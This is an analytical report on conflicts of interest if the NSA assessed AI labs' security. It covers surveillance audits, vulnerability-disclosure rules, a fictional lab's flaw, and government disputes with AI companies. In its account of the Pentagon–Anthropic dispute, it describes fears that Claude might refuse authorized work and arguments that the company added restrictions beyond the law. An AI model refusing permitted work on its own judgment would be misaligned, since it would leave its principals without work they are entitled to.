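If an FBI agent wrongly records a search as being about a foreigner, the search needs no advance approval and escapes the audit that covers every US-person search, although auditors may catch it in a sample. From September to November 2024, the government reported 2,275 US-person searches by the FBI and found 56 others that staff had wrongly labeled as not involving a US person, a small number that includes only the mistakes somebody noticed.

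Samples can also mislead. In the 17 FBI divisions that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered in March 2025, 0.9 percent of searches lacked a proper reason, but one division's rate was 11.6 percent. In an earlier period, the FBI's overall error rate was 5.29 percent, mostly because one analyst had misunderstood the rules. Without that analyst, it would have been 1.61 percent.

The fall in the FBI's searches may overstate how far its viewing of Americans' messages has declined, even apart from the filters. The Justice Department has heard that some FBI staff now read through Section 702 data by hand to avoid the paperwork and audits that come with a search, which exposes Americans' messages without adding to the count.

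Untracked searches always make the reported total too low, but their effect on the compliance rate depends on how many of them broke the rules, which nobody knows. If the FBI had run 1,000 unrecorded US-person searches in addition to 5,000 recorded ones, and 98.5 percent of the recorded ones were proper, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent. Most of the unrecorded searches probably had a decent reason, so the true rate would probably be near the top. But all of them would have skipped the required approval, and if that counts as a violation, the true rate would be about 82 percent.

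### Who checks the agencies now

The people best placed to catch an improper search at the NSA work for the executive branch. The agency's lawyers approve terms for searching content, and Justice Department lawyers later review each US-person search by the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, according to the court's 2025 opinion. This is a serious check, but it works only for recorded searches.

The FISA Court is independent and can refuse to approve a year's procedures until the government fixes them. It must also now hear from at least one outside lawyer in each yearly review. The court has used its power in most of the cases above, usually by ordering changes or further reports. But it has no investigators and depends on the government to report violations. It also does not supervise collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, which is how the NSA would be most likely to pick up information from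 a lab's foreign data center or subsidiary.

Inspectors general can open the files themselves, as the NSA's did for the 2021 report, but their independence looks weaker than it did then. Robert Storch, the NSA's inspector general at the time, later took the same job at the Defense Department. Trump fired him in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Inspectors general have continued to investigate, and the Justice Department's published the review of FBI searches that October. But any inspector general considering an awkward investigation now has a recent reminder that the president can fire them.

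Congress can see classified rulings, question officials and change the law, but the March 2026 ruling shows how little it can do about secrecy. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, reports that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that they expected the ruling to be released within 15 days. The administration did not release it in that time. According to the government's own documentation, officials review such rulings for release within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then demanded an explanation by November 6 (*Senators*, 2026). The ruling was still secret on November 24, when the privacy group EPIC sued for it.

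Congress has been debating the renewal of Section 702 for months while the public can't read the most recent court judgment on how the agencies use it. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that withholding the judgment breaks the law.

PCLOB hardly functions as a board. It needs three of its five members to conduct oversight business. According to Nextgov, Trump pushed its three Democrats to resign in 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The staff can still publish under rules the full board adopted in October 2024, and a quorum approved their Section 702 project that December, but no quorum voted on the result. The staff's report covers only procedures approved through 2025, so it doesn't address the court's ruling on filters, issued two weeks before the report.

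The loss of the board matters to an AI lab mainly because the board could examine classified programs and report on them publicly. The court's reasoning rarely becomes public unless the government releases its opinions, and members of Congress can discuss only what officials have declassified. A lab that wanted to know whether the NSA had been searching for its name would have few independent people to ask, and none of them would be free to tell it.

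### What the record shows about stealing company secrets

None of the violations described in these rulings and reports was an attempt to get an American company's secrets. This is only modest evidence in the NSA's favor, because the public versions leave out many names and numbers, and the published search totals do not separate companies from individuals. Reviewers were looking for broken procedures, so they might not have noticed a pattern of interest in one industry.

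Some NSA staff have deliberately misused surveillance, mostly for personal reasons in the known cases. In 2013 the agency's inspector general told Senator Grassley about 12 substantiated cases since 2003, most of which involved employees looking up partners or people they were attracted to. POGO describes two later incidents. In one, an analyst searched for two people met through an online dating service. In the other, two analysts looked into a foreigner who was thinking of renting a property they owned. These cases show that some people with access will use it for their own purposes, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the agency would organize an operation against a lab, which would need more people and probably a superior's approval.

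Error rates are a poor way to detect either kind of misuse. Suppose NSA analysts search for 1,000 company names in a year and make ten honest mistakes, so 99 percent of the searches are proper. If one of the other 990 searches is a deliberate attempt to find weaknesses in Northlake's network, and auditors catch it, that share falls to 98.9 percent. Readers of the published figure couldn't tell the deliberate search from an eleventh honest mistake.

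The auditors might not catch it. They mostly read the reason the analyst wrote down, and "foreign hackers may be attacking Northlake" is a good reason that will often be true. To find out that the analyst really wanted the lab's network map, they would have to look at what the analyst opened afterward and whom the analyst told. A high compliance rate is therefore good evidence that staff fill in the forms properly and usually understand the rules, but weaker evidence of why they search.

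A low compliance rate also proves little about motives. Under the FBI's rules, if two terms in a batch of 50 have no proper reason, all 50 searches count as violations, so one confused analyst could give the FBI a low rate for the year.

The published rates also don't measure harm that breaks no rule. MUSCULAR gave the NSA a detailed view of two American companies' internal networks, and the agency maintained that the program was lawful. If an assessor already knew about a flaw in Northlake's software from a lawful intercept and left it out of the report to protect a source, the assessor would not have made an improper search or targeted a US person, and the NSA's compliance rate that year could still be 100 percent.

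## Conflicts that arise inside an invited assessment

An assessor has to decide what to tell a lab, and the NSA has its own uses for software flaws and for the labs' models. It can pursue these interests without collecting anything that a lab did not offer. The argument from surveillance law therefore covers only part of the NSA's conflict of interest, namely any wish to collect intelligence from the labs it assesses.

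### What the invitation changes

Surveillance law mostly restrains agencies that act without permission. Its limits on targeting do little to protect Northlake, the fictional Delaware lab, once Northlake has given NSA assessors building passes, network accounts and a map of its servers. The Defense Department manual accepts consent as a basis for collection and may not cover an assessment at all. The main constraint on the agency is its agreement with the lab.

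The White House order of June sets conditions on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure only for models that a developer submits for testing, so Northlake would have to negotiate its own terms for a visit to its network. It would also need to check whom each term binds. A nondisclosure clause that stops the NSA from sharing Northlake's secrets protects the lab, but one that stops Northlake from discussing the findings could keep it from warning a supplier about a faulty product.

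Suppose Northlake gets the NSA to promise to use the lab's confidential information only for the assessment, share it with nobody and delete it within 30 days, and the assessors keep every promise. That would resolve any conflict of interest created by a wish to collect intelligence from Northlake.

### A flaw that Northlake shares with a foreign ministry

In the second week, the assessors examine the software that Northlake uses to manage its servers. Administrators use it to restart machines or reinstall their operating systems remotely, so anyone who controls it more or less controls the servers. The assessors find that a specially written login request lets an intruder in without a password. Neither Northlake nor the software's maker knows about this flaw. A thief already on the lab's internal network could use it to reach the machines that hold the weights of Northlake's model, Heron.

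A foreign defense ministry runs the same software, and the NSA has been trying to get into the ministry's network for two years. Telling Northlake about the flaw would probably lead to a fix that reached the ministry too.

The rules on US persons don't affect this choice, because a flaw in software that thousands of data centers use doesn't identify anyone. Northlake's agreement may not help either, because the lab's "confidential information" doesn't obviously include a mistake in another company's code. The assessors could delete everything they know about Northlake and still keep what they know about the flaw.

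The NSA would have found this flaw only because of the invitation, unlike one that its analysts read about in a hacker's email. Northlake would have given the agency a way into the ministry, and in return it might get a report that leaves out the assessors' most serious finding.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes its rules and history. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. ODNI denied this and revealed the process to show that officials leaned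 toward disclosure. But Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, has said that in the first years only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally.

The choice about Northlake's flaw would also start inside the NSA. A provision in U.S. Code's *Title 50* required the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress which official in each intelligence agency decides whether a flaw must go to review. If the NSA's official submits this one, the steps in the original charter are:

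1. The NSA sends a description to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. The agencies have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they disagree, the members of a review board vote.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the NSA has seven business days to carry it out.

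The software's maker could therefore hear about the flaw within about three weeks. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders a year later, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw.

The board includes the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities, the Search for Buried Treasure, and the US Government* suggests that the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security might favor disclosure, while defense and intelligence officials are more likely to want to keep a flaw secret. The NSA may call experts to support its recommendation. Northlake and the software's maker have no seat and probably wouldn't know the board was discussing the flaw.

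Under a charter revised in 2017, the board must put the public's interest and the security of important systems first, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board would have to estimate how many organizations run the software, how badly an attack could hurt them and how much the ministry's secrets are worth. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle with the first two, because they can't see all the products that contain their code. The NSA can describe in detail what it hopes to get from the ministry, so an official who wanted to keep the flaw secret would have the more concrete case.

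The board can also compromise by telling only selected organizations, limiting how the government uses the flaw, or alerting the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. The assessors might then advise Northlake to isolate its management software from the rest of its network, without giving the real reason. Northlake would be safer and the NSA would keep its access to the ministry, but every other American lab with the same software would remain exposed.

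Many findings would never reach the board because the 2017 charter excludes misconfigured equipment, which accounts for much of what any assessor finds. The NSA would have less reason to hide these findings, though, since a mistake in Northlake's own settings wouldn't help the agency break into a foreign government's network.

### How a nondisclosure agreement could backfire

A flaw is exempt from review if an agency buys it under a nondisclosure agreement or a foreign government shares it under a similar understanding. The agency must report such flaws to the board's chair, but the board doesn't vote on them. Sellers ask for nondisclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. If the NSA had bought Northlake's flaw from a dealer before the visit, it could perhaps keep the flaw out of review even though its assessors later found it themselves.

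According to The Intercept's *Ex-White House Officials Criticize Vague Rules Around Disclosure of Hacking Tools* (2016), two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed closing this gap in a 2016 Harvard report by barring the government from signing nondisclosure agreements when it buys hacking tools. They also doubted that the NSA could be neutral in these decisions when its job is both to protect systems and to gather intelligence.

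Northlake's own agreement could cause a similar problem. The NSA would not have bought anything from the lab, but the 2017 charter's exception also mentions agreements with private-sector partners that limit what the government may disclose. If Northlake protected itself by insisting that the NSA share nothing it learned during the visit, the agency's lawyers could argue that the agency was not free to tell the maker about the flaw, even though the maker could fix it.

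Northlake could avoid this by requiring the assessors to report every flaw to the lab immediately, and by reserving the right to tell the maker. The NSA would then lose control over disclosure before any board met. The NSA might refuse to sign, but Northlake would at least learn something from the refusal. The lab could also record everything the assessors do on its network, so that its own engineers might notice the strange login request.

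### What the published count shows

The only official count comes from a one-page document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including 29 new submissions and 10 flaws that it had decided to keep secret in earlier years. ODNI could not say how many the makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

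A 2019 law requires ODNI to report to Congress every year, and a 2022 amendment requires it to publish the unclassified part. No count for a later year seems to be public. The number of flaws agencies submitted for review and the number they excluded go to the intelligence committees in a classified report, so outsiders can't calculate what share the government keeps.

Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for new submissions in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 and kept about three secret. Such slow growth would fit a 2016 estimate by Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, who put the NSA's whole collection at dozens of flaws with "moderate confidence", according to Fortune (2016).

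These numbers are much less reassuring about Northlake's flaw than about a typical one. The few flaws the board keeps are presumably the ones an agency badly wants, and the NSA has wanted a way into this ministry for two years. The board could disclose 90 percent of flaws on average and still keep nearly every flaw of this kind.

If the board kept the flaw secret, Northlake could be exposed for a long time. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws that a private seller had made available to the government. Those flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone disclosed them or the maker accidentally removed them. Heron would be long obsolete by then, but thieves could have used the same login request against each of its successors.

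### Reasons to expect disclosure

The NSA would have good reasons to disclose the flaw anyway. Other countries' hackers could find it too, and American labs, banks and government offices may run the same software. The NSA learned the danger of keeping a flaw secret after it built hacking tools around one in Microsoft Windows. The tools leaked, and in 2017 attackers used the flaw in WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that did enormous damage worldwide.

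People who have worked on these decisions say defensive concerns are considered. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because the flaws were so dangerous. Morgan Adamski, a former senior official at US Cyber Command, expects AI to force "a real equity conversation", according to Defense One (2026). She said that if the government exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, it will have to be able to defend American critical infrastructure against the same flaw.

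AI probably strengthens the case for disclosure. A secret flaw is valuable only while few people know about it, and models that search code quickly make it more likely that someone else will soon find it. If these models also find many new flaws, the NSA loses less by giving one up. But an agency that expects its flaw to last six months instead of seven years might use it quickly and disclose it afterward, leaving Northlake exposed in the meantime. Healey and Daniel argue that the coming surge in discovered flaws requires changes to the process.

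The default of disclosing flaws could also change. The 2017 charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases", but it is a policy that a president can rewrite as long as the intelligence committees are told. The law requires only reports to Congress. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration keeping flaws secret by default, since it had promised more offensive hacking.

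The NSA would probably disclose most of the flaws its assessors found in commercial software, but Northlake would still not know whether its report was complete. The missing flaws would tend to be serious, because a flaw that gives access to a foreign ministry's servers also gives access to Northlake's.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. AI models now find flaws faster than companies can fix them. Gold Eagle is meant to stop people from searching the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. Participation is voluntary, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

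Gold Eagle does not change who decides about Northlake's flaw. The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or require the NSA to hand over flaws it wants to keep. Gold Eagle also does not affect the testing of frontier models, which K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes as continuing separately.

Gold Eagle could make the NSA more likely to disclose the flaw. If a bank's AI model found the same login flaw and the bank reported it, the maker would fix it whatever the NSA preferred, so the NSA would have little reason to keep quiet at Northlake. This benefit may be modest, though. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organizations decide what to fix first.

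Companies might also hesitate to report flaws to a clearinghouse in which the NSA has a part. The Treasury leads it but must consult the NSA's director, among others. The order does not bar the NSA from using a reported flaw before the maker has fixed it. If the agency could see what others were about to search, it might also learn which of the flaws it keeps secret would soon be found. There is no public evidence that it has done either. Still, GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concludes that the project depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share what it finds. Companies also have a legal worry, because K&L Gates noted in July that the main protections for those that share such information were authorized only until September 30.

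### The NSA as a customer

The NSA also wants the labs' products. In August, Kosiba asked for access to "all the models" and added that "we're going to take advantage of that". According to Defense One, a June national security directive requires intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

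The NSA's relationship with Anthropic is the best-documented example. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* relays Bloomberg reporting that the agency tested Anthropic's Mythos model on flaws in Microsoft software in the spring and was impressed by its speed. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA. Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* adds that the engineers were at least adapting the models to particular tasks, and that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations, probably against China and Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) treats the offensive use as unconfirmed.

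Mythos has also exposed the government's own weaknesses. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and intelligence agencies tested classified systems together, and that the model identified flaws within hours. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official Finley quotes was more cautious, noting that finding flaws within hours does not mean exploiting them in that time. If the NSA now assessed Anthropic, each might know a good deal about the other's weaknesses, which could make both reluctant to cause trouble for the other.

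An assessor that depends on a lab's model has a reason to be lenient with the lab. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute over export controls. Suppose NSA assessors later found that thieves could easily copy the model's weights. A harsh report might lead the Commerce Department to restrict the model again, and the assessors' colleagues would lose a tool they were using. The assessors might instead describe the problem as moderate and trust the company to fix it quietly. They could do so without lying, because rating the severity of a weakness is partly a matter of judgment.

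The same wish could make a report harsher if the lab had refused to supply the agency or had attached conditions. Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, although a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, but nobody has publicly shown that it was involved in that decision. Still, the episode shows that officials will use a security label in a contract dispute. An assessor could also recommend that a lab move its weights to a government building, which might protect them from Chinese hackers but would also put them within the agency's reach.

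The June directive encourages the NSA to buy from many labs, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. But the agency would then be judging competing suppliers. If it gave one lab a mild report and a rival a severe one, the difference could reflect the labs' security or the NSA's experience as a customer, and neither lab could easily tell which.

The NSA, which breaks into networks, also seems to have gotten access to Mythos before CISA, the main civilian agency that defends them. The NSA had been testing the model since the spring. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on June 11 that officials were still considering whether CISA should use it to scan federal networks.

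None of this requires the NSA to watch a US person. A lab could reduce the problem by asking for a screen between the assessors and the people who buy or use its models.

### Separate assessors

Critics of the government's model testing have objected to its secrecy, and their objections would apply more strongly to secret assessments of a lab's defenses. The nonprofit Protect Democracy brought the lawsuit over the testing framework that Hale covered, and alleged that the secrecy could hide corruption. If the suit forced the government to publish the framework, labs could see what limits on use the NSA had accepted and ask for the same in a security assessment, but they still would not know what an assessor had left out of a report.

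Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published list of ways into Northlake would help thieves. But other people with security clearances could check a secret report. In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department choose federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that could catch the NSA's errors in testing models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the Federation considers the extra time and cost manageable.

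Such a center could examine Northlake's security too, and its staff would have less reason than NSA employees to care about the foreign ministry. But the NSA sponsors one of the centers the proposal names, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process also covers flaws that government contractors discover. If a Lincoln Laboratory engineer found the login flaw while working for the Defense Department, the same board could decide to keep it secret.

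A separate assessor would therefore help Northlake mainly if it had to report to the lab. Northlake could hire a private firm or research center under a contract requiring it to disclose every flaw to the lab immediately, without prior review by an intelligence agency. The NSA could brief the assessors on how foreign services attack such networks, but it would not receive the results. Northlake would lose some of the NSA's skill, and the agency might withhold its best intelligence from outsiders. The assessors would also depend on the lab for their fee, which could tempt them to soften their findings. That conflict of interest is more familiar and easier to manage, because Northlake's board or insurer could pay a second firm to check the first one's work.

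## Whether protecting US AI leadership gives agencies the same interests as the labs

An NSA assessor might be tempted to keep a software flaw secret or judge a supplier leniently. These temptations matter less if the agency wants American labs to be secure more than it wants anything else from them. The last premise of the argument from surveillance law is that the NSA wants what the labs want, because the United States is competing with China in AI and a stolen model would help China.

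### The case for shared interests

Official policy supports this premise. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on defense, homeland security and intelligence officials to help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. The White House order of June 2026 made it policy to work with companies to harden their computer systems "against external threats". The same month, Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the memorandum gave agencies until October to set up a program with the frontier labs for sharing threat intelligence, red-teaming AI together and helping to secure advanced systems. Security assessments would fit into such a program.

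The NSA also has its own reasons to want the labs protected. If Chinese hackers copied the weights of Heron, the model made by the fictional Delaware lab Northlake, Congress would ask why the agency that watches those hackers hadn't anticipated the theft. The theft could also disrupt the NSA's operations. If the agency were using Heron to find flaws in Chinese military networks, China could run its stolen copy on the same networks and fix the flaws before the NSA could use them.

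The NSA would gain little from a secret route to a model's weights, because it can ask labs for access and they have already let it use some of their best models. Any route it left open could also be found and used by other intruders, including Chinese spies. The agency therefore has strong reason to tell a lab about ordinary weaknesses, such as a stolen password or a badly configured server.

The case is weaker for a flaw that few attackers could exploit, for instance because doing so takes enormous computing power. Weaknesses in encryption are often of this kind. The NSA might think it could use such a flaw for years before anyone else did.

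### The warning about copied models

The agencies have also helped the labs in practice. On September 8, the NSA announced a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA that accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The resulting model is usually worse than the original but costs much less than developing one from scratch.

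Distillation doesn't require the weights, so even a perfectly guarded data center wouldn't prevent it. A lab has to recognize the suspicious accounts among millions of honest customers. An intelligence agency may know which company is behind those accounts, and every lab can learn what to look for from a public warning.

The advisory is good evidence that the agencies will side with the labs against Chinese competitors. It is a weak test of whether they would do so when it hurts their own interests, because the NSA doesn't lose a hacking tool when a lab closes a fake account. Events later in the year tested this better.

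### The request to pause codebreaking research

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve these problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. Governments and companies expected to have years to adopt them.

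In 2026 the labs' models made that schedule look too slow. According to VandeHei, private talks between the labs and the administration began in the summer. The labs had not broken commonly used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times' account that the NSA asked the two labs to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic has held off since October and that Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. Reuters' sources say OpenAI also paused, but VandeHei is unsure whether all the labs complied. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, though several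 news organizations have reported the request.

More restrictions may follow the pause. Reuters reports that the NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies. The rules would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and would limit commercial users' ability to use models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA is also considering whether to require that it see any significant codebreaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

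If binding, these would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many strong encryption programs. The Commerce Department has traditionally handled such controls. Private employees on sensitive government projects often have clearances, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

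The June order does little to help the labs here. Its statement about mandatory licensing covers the development and release of new models, but a rule about who may study encryption could apply to models that a lab has already built. The statement also rules out only section 3 as authority for licensing, so the government could look for authority elsewhere.

### The companies' statement of December 5

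On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing other discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the faster move in a joint statement, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

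The government's messages seemed to conflict. The NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement it issued the same day with CISA and the national cyber director's office found no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true of a serious weakness that nobody can exploit easily yet. Investors reacted before the question was settled, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

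On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to ease concerns with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They explained that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in encryption methods while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected methods and will not publish how or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

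According to the statement, the companies cooperated closely with the government, promptly telling officials about the weaknesses and asking for their views on how much to make public and when. Both companies now limit who can see the findings. They have strengthened security for their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

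The statement defends the research as "best practice in cryptography", because people trust a code only after many experts have failed to break it. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. It doesn't confirm the NSA's request or announce a pause, but it reads like a polite objection to the slowdown the NSA had reportedly asked for.

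OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating the next day. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. The labs may therefore accept the NSA's authority while doubting that a long pause is wise.

### In defense of the NSA

The NSA had strong reasons to ask for a pause in the research. These codes protect bank logins, private messages and power grids as well as government secrets. Once someone publishes a way to break a code, anybody with enough computing power can try it. Replacing the code everywhere takes years, so a delay gives defenders more time. A June executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

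Upgrades also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If China stole an unpublished codebreaking method from a lab, it might be able to read years of stored American messages. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared such a theft.

The best evidence of the NSA's good faith is that it warned the public, and did so sooner than even the companies expected. An agency that wanted only to exploit the discoveries would have kept quiet, because foreign governments can read the warning too, and if they replace their weak encryption, the NSA will find it harder to read their messages.

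Still, the warning revealed less than it could have. The NSA's guidance tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not state that anyone has broken or weakened these methods. A foreign ministry that read it would know it should upgrade, but not which of its systems was most at risk.

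The proposed first look is harder to defend than the pause. The NSA may store encrypted foreign messages until it can read them, so a new codebreaking method could let it read a very large archive. An agency that learned of the method first could use it abroad before other countries had upgraded their encryption. It would also have a reason to delay publication a little longer than defenders needed. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the labs' findings in this way, but the government could remove the temptation by giving the first look to CISA or NIST, neither of which breaks foreign codes.

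Critics also doubt that the restrictions would work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is imperfect, because those estimates cover the models' general abilities and the pause affects one line of research. Still, a measure meant to protect the American lead could also reduce it.

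Foreign researchers would lose the most. Another source told Reuters that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. A lab would have to seek exemptions or leave the work to Americans, as with the June directive that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government and the labs had already clashed over military uses of AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

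Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

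The department had relied on two separate legal grounds, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal and baseless, calling it "unlawful retaliation" and finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

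On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

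In an essay for CNAS, Anne Neuberger defends the government's position. She argues that Anthropic overreached, because a company with no responsibility for protecting the country should not add restrictions to those set by Congress and the courts. But she finds it unclear why the Pentagon wanted the freedom to use AI to analyze commercial data about Americans.

In this dispute, "risk" meant that a supplier might not do what its customer wanted. Neither court was deciding whether a thief could steal Claude's weights. A lab could have excellent defenses against China and still count as a risk in this sense, which would matter if the same government later graded its security.

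The episode also counts against the idea that protecting American AI outranks the government's other aims. The Pentagon was willing to cut off one of the country's leading labs over contract terms. The NSA, which is part of the same department, got exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models, according to Defense One. Its uses included testing the defenses of US military networks. So even officials within the Defense Department disagreed about what they wanted from the company.

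### The country, the agency and the company

Even Neuberger, who thinks Washington and Silicon Valley are on the same side, says their missions are fundamentally different. The government has to keep people safe, while technology companies have to build things people want to buy. The NSA's interests also differ from the country's, because the agency has its own operations to protect.

| Situation | The country's interest | The NSA's interest | The lab's interest |
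|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hackers go after a model's weights | Stop the theft | Stop the theft, and protect any source that revealed it | Stop the theft, and keep customers' trust |
| A model finds a weakness in common encryption | Replace the encryption before attackers learn the method | Protect government systems, and perhaps read foreign messages first | Protect its own systems, and continue the research |
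| An unreleased model is very good at hacking | Delay release only as long as defenders need | Have time to test the model, and use it early | Release the model before a competitor does |
| A lab limits military uses of its model | A capable military that stays within the law | A capable model with few restrictions | Keep its principles, its staff and the contract |

All three parties most clearly have the same interest when hackers try to steal a model's weights, which is the kind of threat a security assessment covers. This is the best reason to think an NSA assessor would usually be honest with a lab.

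The agencies' and labs' interests differ over how to use or control what a lab has made. VandeHei compares the NSA's undisclosed scrutiny of unreleased models, some of which it has delayed, to "a secret regulatory regime". A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would want American models released quickly. The delays mean that officials sometimes put other concerns before the American lead, and the labs can't predict when. Delaying a model may still be sensible, and VandeHei praises the officials' handling of the encryption problem.

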